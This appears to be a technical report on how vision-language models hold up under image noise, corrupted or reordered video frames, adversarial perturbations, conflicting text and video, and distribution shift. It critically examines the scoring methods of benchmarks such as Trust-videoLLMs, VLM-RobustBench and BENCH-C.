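# Robustness of vision-language models to noise, distribution shift and conflicting modalities, and its relation to overall trustworthiness

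## Vision-language models, the four components of robustness, and how they are scored

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images or video and text as input and produces text. Developers have built such models into driving systems, diagnostic software and document processing, as Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) note in *VLM-RobustBench*, a benchmark that tests these models on damaged images. In use, the input is often worse than anything in an ordinary test. Sensors add noise in poor light, compression smears detail, frames go missing, and the question may contain a false claim about the picture. Robustness is the degree to which a model's answers stay correct under such conditions.

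Researchers usually treat robustness as one part of trustworthiness, which also includes things like avoiding harmful output and protecting private data. Only testing can show whether a model that resists one kind of disturbance also resists the others, or is trustworthy in general, and the results depend a good deal on the scoring method.

### How a video becomes input to a language model

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, and it represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. To put a video in front of such a model, one has to turn it into embeddings of the same kind. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, write the usual procedure as

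$$z_{1:L} = P(E_v(x_{1:T}))$$

Here $x_{1:T}$ are the frames. The encoder $E_v$, a neural network, converts frames or short clips into visual features. The connector $P$, in the simplest case a single linear layer, maps those features into the language model's embedding space. The language model takes the resulting sequence of $L$ embeddings and the question as input and generates an answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the same arrangement for still images in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

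The system first picks which frames to use. If the limit is 64 evenly spaced frames, a half-hour video gets one about every 28 seconds, so the system can miss a five-second event entirely, and no later stage can recover it. A larger $L$ keeps finer detail but uses more memory and computation, as Wu and colleagues explain, while stronger compression can erase brief events and small objects. The video must also share a finite context window with the instructions, the earlier conversation and the answer.

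Models differ in how they convey the order of video frames to the language model. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL puts a written time, such as "3.0 seconds", before each piece of video, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Its predecessor encoded time in the tokens' position numbers, which became very large and sparse for long videos. Keye-VL-2.0 treats each sampled frame as a separate image and also puts a timestamp before it, partly for simplicity, according to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). MOSS-VL departs from the standard pipeline by keeping image tokens in a separate store, outside the language model's input sequence. Special layers inside the language model read from that store by cross-attention, a mechanism for looking up information in a second sequence. For each frame, the input sequence contains only a timestamp and one placeholder. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report*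 (2026) gives a sampling rate of 1 to 16 frames per second, depending on motion, with 1 or 2 as typical.

Corruption, distribution shift and adversarial perturbations all reach the encoder through the pixels. Corruption is degradation of the image that nobody designed to mislead the model. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data in use. The picture may be perfectly sharp, but of a kind that was rare in the encoder's training data, such as a view from a drone. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixels that an attacker computes so that the model fails while a human viewer notices little or nothing.

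Temporal disturbance removes or reorders frames but leaves each remaining frame intact. A model that receives written timestamps can in principle use them to restore the order of shuffled frames, but only if the tester keeps each frame's original timestamp instead of writing new ones after shuffling. Modalities, which are kinds of input such as text and video, can conflict even when the video is clear and the question is grammatical. The conflict arises inside the language model, where evidence from the two inputs supports different answers.

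### Trustworthiness as benchmarks define it

Benchmarks of trustworthiness for these models mostly use five dimensions, which they inherit from earlier work on text-only language models. Zhang and colleagues define them roughly as follows:

- Truthfulness concerns errors in the information a model gives, whether they come from its own limits or from misleading input.
- Robustness is consistency and resistance under distribution shift or perturbed input, natural or adversarial.
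- Safety means that responses do not cause harm, for instance through toxic content or help with a crime.
- Fairness is freedom from outcomes that put some group of users at a disadvantage.
- Privacy covers both recognizing a risk of disclosure and protecting personal data from requests that have no right to it.

An overall trustworthiness score combines all this. It can include both how well a model captions a painting and how often it refuses to give out a celebrity's address, and there is no obvious reason why the two should be correlated.

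The boundaries between the dimensions are also partly a matter of choice. Zhang and colleagues divide robustness into out-of-distribution (OOD) and adversarial robustness, and put prompts with false claims under truthfulness. Trust-videoLLMs, the benchmark this report examines most closely, treats misleading prompts as a separate component of robustness. Judging a text's sentiment when it is shown beside an irrelevant picture counts as OOD robustness in one scheme and as handling several modalities in the other. A claim such as "robustness goes with trustworthiness" can therefore mean different things on different benchmarks, even if the models behave the same way.

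### Trust-videoLLMs and its four components

Wang, Chen and colleagues presented Trust-videoLLMs in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (AAAI 2026). They tested 23 models, 5 commercial and 18 open, on 30 tasks across the five dimensions. The longer June 2025 version, *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, contains much of the detail. The 6,955 videos range from five seconds to over half an hour. The team took 3,652 from existing datasets and 550 from YouTube, and mostly generated the other 2,753 with AI tools. The robustness tasks use about 15% of the videos. No model received more than 64 frames per video.

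The commercial models were Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5. All are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The design is still worth close study because it splits robustness more finely than most benchmarks do and the paper reports enough numbers for a reader to check the arithmetic.

| Component | Example | Where the disturbance enters | Scoring |
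|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | The model captions aerial footage of floods and fires. | Pixels | Caption quality, less a drop on noisy videos |
| Temporal | The model answers a question about a clip with missing or shuffled frames. | List of frames | Drop |
| Adversarial | The model classifies a video whose key frames carry a computed perturbation. | Pixels, under an attacker's control | Drop |
| Multimodal interaction | The model judges the sentiment of a sentence that comes with a video of the opposite mood. | Meeting of text and video | Mostly accuracy |

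The OOD component combines unfamiliar footage and ordinary noise, although a model can have trouble with one and not the other. The last column of the table matters more for what follows, because the four components do not share a scale or a direction. A higher score is better for OOD and multimodal interaction but worse for the other two.

### Absolute scores and drop scores

Let $A_c$ be a model's accuracy on clean input and $A_d$ its accuracy on the same questions after a disturbance. Three scores are in common use:

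$$\text{absolute} = A_d \qquad \text{drop} = A_c - A_d \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{A_c - A_d}{A_c}$$

Someone choosing a model for a foggy harbor needs the absolute score, which is the share of correct answers in fog. Someone studying how fog affects a model needs a drop. The absolute score mixes robustness with general ability, so a strong model can rank first even if fog greatly reduces its accuracy. The drop measures only the loss from clean accuracy $A_c$, but it can never exceed $A_c$, so a weak model has little to lose. Dividing the drop by $A_c$ corrects for this, but the result is unstable when $A_c$ is close to zero.

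The choice can reverse a ranking. These are two models from the adversarial classification task of Wang and colleagues, with the drops worked out from their printed accuracies:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 64% | 5 points | 7.2% |
| LongVA-7B | 37% | 34% | 3 points | 8.1% |

GPT-4o's absolute score is 30 points higher than LongVA's, but LongVA's score drops less, by three points rather than five. GPT-4o has the smaller relative drop, since five points are a smaller share of 69 than three are of 37. The measures differ more sharply on the noise task, where GPT-4o fell 26.2 points, from 67.5% to 41.3%, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell 14.1 points, from 44.5% to 30.4%. GPT-4o was still right more often on noisy video, but it lost more in both absolute and relative terms.

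The drop in accuracy doesn't measure robustness when a model performs very poorly to begin with. A program that ignores the video and guesses among the options has an expected drop of zero, which is a perfect score. Similarly, Video-ChatGPT-7B, an early open model, had 1% accuracy on the adversarial classification task both before and after the attack, and it ranked first among the 16 models in the printed table for that task.

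Wang and colleagues average the drops in accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Precision is how often a model is correct when it gives a particular answer, recall is how often it gives that answer when it should, and F1 combines the two. Video-ChatGPT's precision rose from 15% to 33% while the other three measures did not change, so its average drop was $(0 - 18 + 0 + 0)/4 = -4.5$ points. A negative drop counts as better than no drop.

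One correct answer in 100 videos is enough to produce these figures. Suppose the model chose that answer option only once, and the benchmark weights each option by how often it is the right one. If the option is right for 15 of the 100 videos, the precision is 15% and the F1 is 1.9%. If it is right for 33, the precision is 33% and the F1 is still 1.9%, and both pairs match the printed values. The attack seems to have moved the model's one correct answer to a different video, and the scoring method counted this as the best adversarial robustness in the table.

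The effect also appears in the component ranks. Video-ChatGPT ranks fifth of 23 in temporal robustness, which is scored by the drop in performance, but last in multimodal interaction, which is scored by accuracy. It is also last or next to last in nearly every task that requires understanding a video.

The component totals also have problems. The stated formula for OOD robustness is half the difference between the caption score and the noise drop. LLaVA-Video-72B has a caption score of 26.1 and a noise drop of 14.5 points, which should give 5.8, but the printed total is 13.0, the highest of any model. For most of the models with a printed caption score, the total is within about 0.1 of half that score, so the noise drop may have been entered as a fraction (0.145) instead of in points (14.5). If so, noise barely affects the OOD ranking, which mostly reflects how well the models caption aerial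 footage.

In the multimodal interaction score, it is unclear how the term for questions with spelling and grammar errors is calculated. Wang and colleagues describe it as a drop, yet they add it to two accuracies, which would reward a larger loss. At least some totals fit plain accuracy instead. For example, LLaVA-Video-7B scores 67.0, 18.8 and 61.1 on the three tasks, a mean of 49.0, and its printed total is 48.9. Scored this way, multimodal interaction is the component in which general ability counts most directly. That may be one reason why, of the four components, its ranking of the 23 models is the closest to their ranking by overall trustworthiness.

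### Changes in both directions, and sampling error

A drop of two points does not mean that a disturbance changed two answers in a hundred. It may have spoiled seven and repaired five. Saxena and colleagues separate the two. Let $h$ be the share of questions that go from correct to wrong (harmful flips) and $g$ the share that go from wrong to correct (helpful flips). Then

$$\text{drop} = h - g$$

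On MMBench, a set of mostly perceptual questions about images, strong corruption produced 6.33% harmful and 1.78% helpful flips, averaged over the models tested, so most of the changes were harmful. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder, exam-like questions with ten options, mild corruption produced 2.16% harmful and 1.74% helpful flips. Accuracy fell by only 0.42 points, although nearly 4% of the answers changed. For one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, helpful flips on MMMU-Pro outnumbered harmful ones. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that the model hardly uses the images on that test, which seems more plausible than corruption improving its vision.

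Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, which covers 13 models and 19 types of corruption. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy by changing wrong answers to correct ones, but these changes were unstable, and the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options got worse. A model can also keep its answer while its support for that answer weakens, which neither accuracy nor a count of flips can detect.

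The flips also determine how far one can trust a drop. Each question contributes +1 if the model loses it, −1 if the model gains it and 0 otherwise, and the drop is the mean of these values. With $n$ independent questions its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{h + g - (h - g)^2}{n}}$$

Trust-videoLLMs uses 200 videos in each of its noise and temporal tasks. If 10% of the answers in one task change, with 12 becoming wrong and 8 becoming right, accuracy drops by 2 points with a standard error of about 2.2. The 95% interval for the drop runs from roughly −2.4 to 6.4 points, so the data are consistent with a moderate loss, no effect or a small improvement. If 20% of the answers change, the standard error grows to about 3.2 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many videos.

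Comparing two models is even harder, because each model's drop has its own error. With 200 videos and 10% of answers changed for each model, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points if the two errors are independent. The adversarial classification task has only 100 videos, which raises the standard error to about 4.5 points. The two-point gap between GPT-4o and LongVA in the table above is well below that, so the reversal there illustrates how the scores work but is not evidence about which model resists attacks better. Some changed answers may also not come from the disturbance, because a model that draws its answers partly at random will change a few between two runs of the clean test. Running the clean test a second time shows how many.

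These uncertainties don't explain large drops such as GPT-4o's loss of 26.2 points on noisy video, which is several times any plausible standard error. But the temporal scores range only from −3.8 to 4.2 points across all 23 models, and assuming a tenth of the answers changed, all of them are within two standard errors of zero.

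## Noise and image corruption

Image corruption degrades the signal but leaves the scene familiar, and unlike an adversarial attack, it is not designed to fool the model. The boundary between corruption and distribution shift is somewhat loose. Snowfall, for example, hides parts of a road and also changes how the road looks. Benchmarks classify it as corruption mainly because a program can add it to a clear image.

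Most tests corrupt images in ways that leave the right answer unchanged, so testers can compare accuracy before and after. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built in 2019 for image classifiers, takes pictures with known labels and applies standard kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and compression at several strengths. Benchmarks for vision-language models mostly keep this design but ask questions about the images instead of asking for labels.

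### Which corruptions do the most harm

VLM-RobustBench applies 42 corruptions at three strengths, plus seven transforms that are either on or off, such as mirroring. That makes 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues ran nine open models through all of them, using 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, and also had each model answer with the image removed. Four of their measures matter here:

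- The worst-case drop is a model's largest loss of accuracy in any of the 133 settings.
- The severe-failure rate is the share of settings that cost the model more than a tenth of its clean accuracy.
- Visual gain is clean accuracy minus accuracy without the image, so it shows how much the picture helps.
- Relative corruption error is the drop divided by the visual gain. At 100%, the corrupted picture is worth no more than no picture at all. The mean relative corruption error averages this over the 133 settings.

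Relative corruption error avoids much of the floor problem of plain drop scores because it compares the accuracy lost to corruption with the accuracy the image contributes. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on clean MMBench images and 42.0% with no image, a visual gain of 48.2 points. The worst corruption setting lowered its score to 60.0%, a relative corruption error of 63%, but the mean error over all settings was only 5.2%.

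Most corruptions do very little, then, and a few do a great deal. These are average drops in MMBench accuracy for two model families, in points:

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL, mild | Qwen3-VL, medium | Qwen3-VL, strong | InternVL3.5, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
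| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Upsampling enlarges an image by interpolating new pixels between the old ones. Elastic distortion bends parts of the image, and glass blur swaps pixels with their near neighbors, resembling the view through frosted glass. Shot noise is the grain in a picture taken in poor light. Of the 133 settings on MMBench, every model did worst under strong upsampling.

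How bad an image looks does not reliably predict how much a model's performance drops. Heavy JPEG compression barely lowered scores, while the mildest glass blur lowered them by 8.1 points on average. Saxena and colleagues point out that glass blur does less harm as the severity setting rises. This may be a real quirk of the models, or it may mean that the three severity settings are not ordered by how much they damage the image.

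The results for the on/off transforms should be interpreted more cautiously. Turning the image upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, inverting its colors by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. The questions and answer key stayed the same, even though mirroring an image moves a cup from one side of a plate to the other. MMBench includes questions about spatial relations, so some answers marked wrong were probably correct for the altered image.

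Saxena and colleagues suggest that bending an image does more harm than compressing it because the encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes features for each. Compression and dimming leave the layout inside a patch roughly intact, whereas bending and interpolation change it, so the patches no longer resemble those from training. This is a hypothesis, and it fits one of their own results badly. Strong downsampling also interpolates, yet it lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 4.9 points.

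Work on CLIP, a widely used family of image encoders, suggests a more general mechanism. According to the literature review in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Bao and colleagues found that the encoder's features for different images become more similar as corruption grows, both within and between object classes. The language model then has less information to tell the images apart.

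Larger models are not reliably more robust. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-8B had a worst-case drop of 30.2 points, against 26.3 for the 4B model. The 8B model began 1.8 points ahead and ended 2.1 points behind, at 60.0% against 62.1%, so its higher starting score does not explain the larger drop. However, the 3.9-point difference between the drops could be due to chance, since its standard error is roughly 2.4 points if the errors in the two drops are independent. The 30B model lost 29.4 points in its worst setting but had the lowest mean relative corruption error of the three, at 3.5%, against 3.9% for the 4B model and 5.2% for the 8B. In the InternVL3.5 family, the mean error falls steadily with size, from 7.7% to 6.0%.

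On MMMU-Pro, images raise scores by only 11.9 points on average, and dividing by such a small gain makes the ratio unstable. Qwen3-VL-4B's ratio exceeded 100% under strong upsampling and strong elastic distortion, which Saxena and colleagues call "truly adversarial". But the model scored 24.1% with either corrupted image and 24.4% with no image, a difference of about two questions.

### The probabilities behind an answer

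*Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, BENCH-C, and an accompanying score to measure damage that accuracy misses. BENCH-C applies 19 corruptions at five severities. To build it, the team tested three small models under corruption on about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks. They kept 849, favoring questions that varied in content and on which the models kept changing their answers. This selection makes the benchmark sensitive, but the performance drops it measures probably overstate the loss on ordinary questions.

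The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options before and after corruption. It uses two quantities:

- Uncertainty, $S$, is the entropy of the probabilities, scaled so that 0 means everything on one option and 1 means an even spread.
- Calibration error, $C$, is the gap between the probability of the chosen option and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong.

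Write $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ for the changes under corruption, and $[x]_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Then

$$\text{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

The first term lowers the score when calibration worsens. The second lowers it further if the model also becomes more certain. The third applies when the model becomes less certain even though its calibration improves.

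Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to the correct option and 10% to each of three others. After the image is corrupted, it assigns 85% to a wrong option and 5% to each of the others. Calibration error rises by 0.55, from 0.30 to 0.85, and uncertainty falls by about 0.25, from 0.68 to 0.42. The score is therefore −0.55 − 0.55 × 0.25, or about −0.69.

Accuracy and RAS can also move in opposite directions. Under mild spatter, the accuracy of Idefics3, an open model, rose from 56.0% to 56.7%, but its RAS was negative. This could happen if, out of 100 answers, corruption changed one from wrong to right while the model's confidence stayed at 52%, and lowered its confidence in ten correct answers from 90% to 80%. Accuracy would rise by one percentage point, but calibration error would fall by only 0.04 on the one question and rise by 0.10 on each of the other ten. Sui and colleagues found a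 negative RAS in every case where the mildest corruption raised accuracy.

The third term of the formula is debatable because it cancels part of the credit a model gets for becoming less sure of a wrong answer in fog, which is desirable behavior. The two penalties together come to between 0.02 and 0.03 for each of the 13 models tested, so they have little effect on the ranking. Ranking the models by RAS also gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the plain drop in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.96 in the first version of the paper, although Sui and colleagues stress the disagreements. The score is more useful for examining single answers than for choosing between models.

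It does not require access to a model's internal probabilities. For a closed model, one can ask the same question many times and use the frequencies of the answers instead. On Qwen3-VL-Plus, where Sui and colleagues could compare the two methods, repeated sampling gave a score of −0.036 and the probabilities gave −0.037.

### Do stronger models lose more?

On BENCH-C, the models that were most accurate on clean images tended to lose the most accuracy when the images were corrupted. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest clean accuracy, at 66.7%, and lost 11.5 points, while Emu3 had the lowest, at 35.2%, and lost 4.1 points. Across all 13 models, clean accuracy and the size of the drop have a rank correlation of 0.86.

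Wang and colleagues report the same tendency for video. They added two kinds of noise, with a probability of 0.3, to 200 clips from MVBench, a multiple-choice test of video understanding. Gaussian noise shifts pixel values by small random amounts, and salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. The probability presumably refers to frames or pixels. It can't refer to whole videos, because one model lost 41.9 points of accuracy, and noise in 30% of the clips could hardly lower accuracy by more than about 30 points.

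| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 41.3% | 26.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.4% | 22.5% | 41.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.5% | 30.4% | 14.1 |

The drops that Wang and colleagues report with percent signs are in percentage points, as the two accuracies for Claude 4 Sonnet confirm. Among the open models, accuracy fell by 8.5 points for InternVL2.5-78B and 1.0 for Oryx1.5-7B, but rose by 2.5 for ShareGPT4Video-8B.

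Wang and colleagues suggest that high clean accuracy may come from overfitting to clean data, which makes a model less robust to noise. A simpler explanation is that models with high clean accuracy have more accuracy to lose. ShareGPT4Video scored 41.0% and 28.4% on two other samples of 100 clean MVBench clips, so its clean accuracy may have been not far above chance. Its gain of 2.5 points amounts to five videos.

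Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not fit the simpler explanation as easily. It started slightly below GPT-4o and lost far more, ending at about chance level for four options. If the noise affected 30% of the frames, the rest were still clean, so such a large drop is odd. Refusals, or answers that the scoring program could not read, would also produce it. The overfitting explanation does not readily explain the gap between these two models either.

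BENCH-C allows a better test because it has more models and reports both clean and corrupted accuracy for each. The correlation between the accuracy drop and clean accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.59 when the drop is measured relative to clean accuracy. But this measure ignores the questions a model would get right by guessing, which would be 25% if every question had four options. Dividing the drop by the part of clean accuracy above 25% changes the correlation to −0.45, so on this measure stronger models lost a somewhat smaller share of what they could lose. The questions may not all have four options, and with 13 models a correlation of −0.45 could be chance. Even so, little remains of the pattern that overfitting was supposed to explain.

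Strong models probably lose accuracy on corrupted images partly because fine detail disappears. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) describes a test in which models identify the font of a piece of text. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, but blur reduced it from 66.7% to 49.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% in every condition. Gemini apparently used small features of the letters that blur removed. Color recognition, which doesn't need such features, stayed above 90% even under severe degradation.

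Longer reasoning did not make up for lost image detail in Qwen3-VL-8B. Saxena and colleagues found that the version that reasons at length before answering scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, 14.8 points more than the ordinary version. With strong upsampling, the scores fell to about 27% and 26%, which removed nearly all of the benefit of the extra reasoning.

A strong model can lose its absolute lead under corruption, but does not always. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) tested models that operate appliances from images. Strong blur cut Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 55.0% to 38.5% and that of a weaker model, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Vision-Pro, from 16.3% to 10.2%. Gemini lost more percentage points but a smaller share of its original success rate, and it remained far ahead. Under heavy compression, Gemini's success rate was 51.1%.

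### Results for newer models

Unlike BENCH-C, *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) found that models with higher clean accuracy tended to lose less under corruption. It tested 23 open video models on driving and everyday clips with 12 synthetic corruptions. Every model lost between 7.8 and 11.4 points, and the rank correlation between clean accuracy and the drop was about −0.74. The strongest models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, both scored about 88% on clean video and lost the least, at 7.9 and 7.8 points. The relation in BENCH-C may not appear here because no model was near the floor; even the weakest scored about 65% on clean clips.

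Hosted models show no clear relation between accuracy on clean images and accuracy lost to noise. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to computer-drawn scenes and asked ten hosted models geometric and physical questions about them. At the heaviest noise level, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1 percentage points and Claude Opus 5 lost 6.1, although their clean scores were similar, at 64.1% and 62.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.1 points. Jawaid and colleagues warn against treating small differences as a precise ranking, and noise over large drawn shapes is an easy test. Blur is also an easy test on some diagrams. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of 170 clean diagrams exactly, and 167 again under the stronger of two blurs.

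Two broader comparisons also found little connection between a model's ability and its robustness to corruption. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which covers models that also take audio, proprietary models led open ones by 10.9 points on clean input, but the two groups' losses under image corruption differed by only 1.3 points. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports that MMRobust-Bench, with 14 corruptions and seven source benchmarks, found a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy.

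Synthetic corruption only approximates bad weather and poor cameras, so He and colleagues added 572 driving clips filmed in real rain, snow, fog or darkness. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2-8B under synthetic versions of all four conditions but lost to it under all four real ones. The real clips come from different sources and have different questions, so the use of artificial weather may not fully explain the reversal. The reversal is still a good reason not to choose a model for a car based on its score on synthetic rain.

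### What helps

The easiest remedy may be to check the software that prepares images for the model. Upsampling did the most harm on MMBench, and resizing is an ordinary step in image processing, so developers can sometimes introduce the damage themselves and can also remove it. There is less reason to degrade images on purpose. *Reading ≠ Seeing* found that mild JPEG compression raised GPT-5.2's font recognition from 53.5% to 61.8%, but only tested this in one model on one narrow task.

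Training on corrupted images has better support. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding resampling, elastic distortion, flips and blur to the training data, since those did the most harm in their tests, but they did not try it. He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the synthetic part of their benchmark, and its accuracy on the real bad-weather clips rose from 76.7% to 81.1%. With 1,716 questions, a gain of that size is unlikely to be sampling error. However, the training also gave the model practice with the same style of question, and separating that effect from the effect of the corrupted images would require a comparison with a model trained on the clean versions of the clips.

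He and colleagues also tried self-distillation, in which a model learns from corrupted video with guidance from a clean version available only during training. This raised accuracy on the real clips from 78.1% to 80.4% with reasoning switched on.

Two related projects train models to handle image corruption explicitly. *Robust-R1* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) trains a model to reason about how an image has degraded before answering. The model beat both general models and earlier robust ones on R-Bench, a benchmark of real-world degradations. *Robust-U1* (2026) uses BAGEL, a model that can generate images as well as interpret them. It first trains the model to reconstruct corrupted images, and later to answer questions using both the corrupted image and the reconstruction. Keeping the corrupted image seems wise, because the model can invent details when it reconstructs missing ones.

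## Distribution shift

The effect of a distribution shift is harder to measure than that of noise, because unfamiliar data have no clean original to serve as a baseline. For example, drone footage of a flood has no street-level version, so the tester has to compare it with different videos, which may be easier or harder regardless of the shift.

### What counts as a shift

Let $P$ be the distribution of the training data and $Q$ the distribution of the data in use. Each item consists of an image or video $X_v$, a question $X_t$ and a correct answer $Y$. A distribution shift is any difference between $P(X_v, X_t, Y)$ and $Q(X_v, X_t, Y)$. Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, sort shifts by the input they affect:

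- In a visual shift the images change and the questions stay about the same, as when a model that learned from street scenes has to describe satellite pictures.
- In a text shift the questions change, for instance from English to Hindi, and the images stay about the same.
- In a joint shift both change, and the way questions go with images may change too.

The relation between input and answer can also shift. If a hospital lowers the size at which it counts a nodule as suspicious, the same scan and question can have a new correct answer. Better vision does not help with this kind of shift, because the model needs the new rule.

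Oh and colleagues measure the size of a shift with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$D_{JS}(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\|M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

where $D_{KL}(P\|M)$ is the average of $\log(P/M)$ over items drawn from $P$. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have nothing in common.

For current models, it is often impossible to tell whether a test set is shifted. Developers of commercial models mostly keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot compute $P$. The formal definition is also a poor guide when the training data cover much of the web and include almost every kind of picture. The divergence compares only proportions, but a model's skill also depends on how many examples it was trained on. Suppose 1% of a billion training images are aerial and a test contains only aerial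 images. If images are classed only as aerial or non-aerial, the divergence is 0.96, close to the maximum, but the model has trained on ten million aerial images and may handle them well.

Training in stages adds another ambiguity, because an image can be unlike anything in the last stage but common in the first. Oh and colleagues define $P$ as the instruction-tuning data, the questions and answers about images that teach a model to follow requests. This makes the theory workable, but "out-of-distribution" then means unlike the instruction data, and the image encoder may have been trained on many similar images earlier.

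### Effective robustness

Image classifiers, which only assign a label to a picture, are easier to study because many of them share one public training set, ImageNet. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used this to separate robustness from general accuracy. They plotted the accuracy of ordinary models on the standard test against their accuracy on a shifted test and fitted a line. The line gives $\beta(x)$, the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with standard accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is what it achieves beyond that:

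$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f))$$

Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% on the shifted one, and those that score 90% usually score 80%.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected from the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68% | +7 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 80% | −4 points |

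Model B is still slightly more accurate than model A on the shifted data, but A does better there than its standard accuracy predicts. A also scores better if we measure only the drop in accuracy, but that measure counts every lost point against the model. Effective robustness accounts for the drop expected of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy.

Training that raises effective robustness can still lower accuracy on shifted data. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers trained on attacked images on groups of nearly identical video frames, counting the worst frame in each group. On one such test, these classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But those with the standard ResNet-50 design were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same design without that training. The training had lowered accuracy on both the standard and shifted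 tests, but it lowered shifted accuracy by less than the line predicted. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask for relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings about. A useful method should raise both effective and relative robustness.

### What the classifier studies found

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The natural shifts among these conditions use only unmodified images. One is ImageNetV2, a new test set whose creators followed ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so harder images are unlikely to explain the classifiers' drop in accuracy. Few tests of vision-language models include a similar comparison with human performance.

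Robustness to artificial corruption was a weak guide to robustness on ImageNetV2. Among models with special robustness training or extra data, the correlation between the two was 0.24, and for robustness to adversarial attacks it was −0.05. These figures are based on averages over many corruptions or attacks. Some single corruptions, such as blur and changed brightness, were better predictors, but training on them added little effective robustness on new photographs. The exception was paintings and sculptures of ImageNet objects, where training with a combination of artificial image changes gave 11.2 points of effective robustness. The reversal that He and colleagues found between synthetic and real bad weather fits the general pattern of artificial tests being weak predictors of robustness to natural shifts.

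Training on larger and more varied data was the main source of improvement on several natural shifts, but the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Quantity alone does not explain this gain, because another model trained on the same Google collection of 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Shrinking ImageNet by a factor of up to 32 lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

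CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made a much larger difference, closing up to 75% of the gap between standard accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift. Radford and colleagues trained it to match web images with their captions, then had it classify ImageNet's categories without any training on ImageNet itself. To find the cause of the gain, Alex Fang and colleagues separately varied the captions, the amount of data, the variety of the images and the training method in a 2022 study. They traced it mainly to the more diverse images.

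A line fitted to ImageNet-trained models shows how much accuracy they usually lose when test images differ from ImageNet. CLIP's training images came from all over the web, so sketches and odd camera angles may have been less of a shift for it. Its position far above the line could therefore mean that it generalizes better, or that the test images were closer to its training data. The same uncertainty applies to any vision-language model trained on web data.

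In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the straight-line relation holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks, and stretched the accuracy scale near 0% and 100% so that a straight line could fit. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for ImageNetV2 ($R^2$ = 0.996) and 98.4% for a satellite task ($R^2$ = 0.984). In the satellite task, 162 models learned from images taken between 2002 and 2013 and were scored on their worst region of the world in 2016 to 2018. Longer training, more data of the same kind or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

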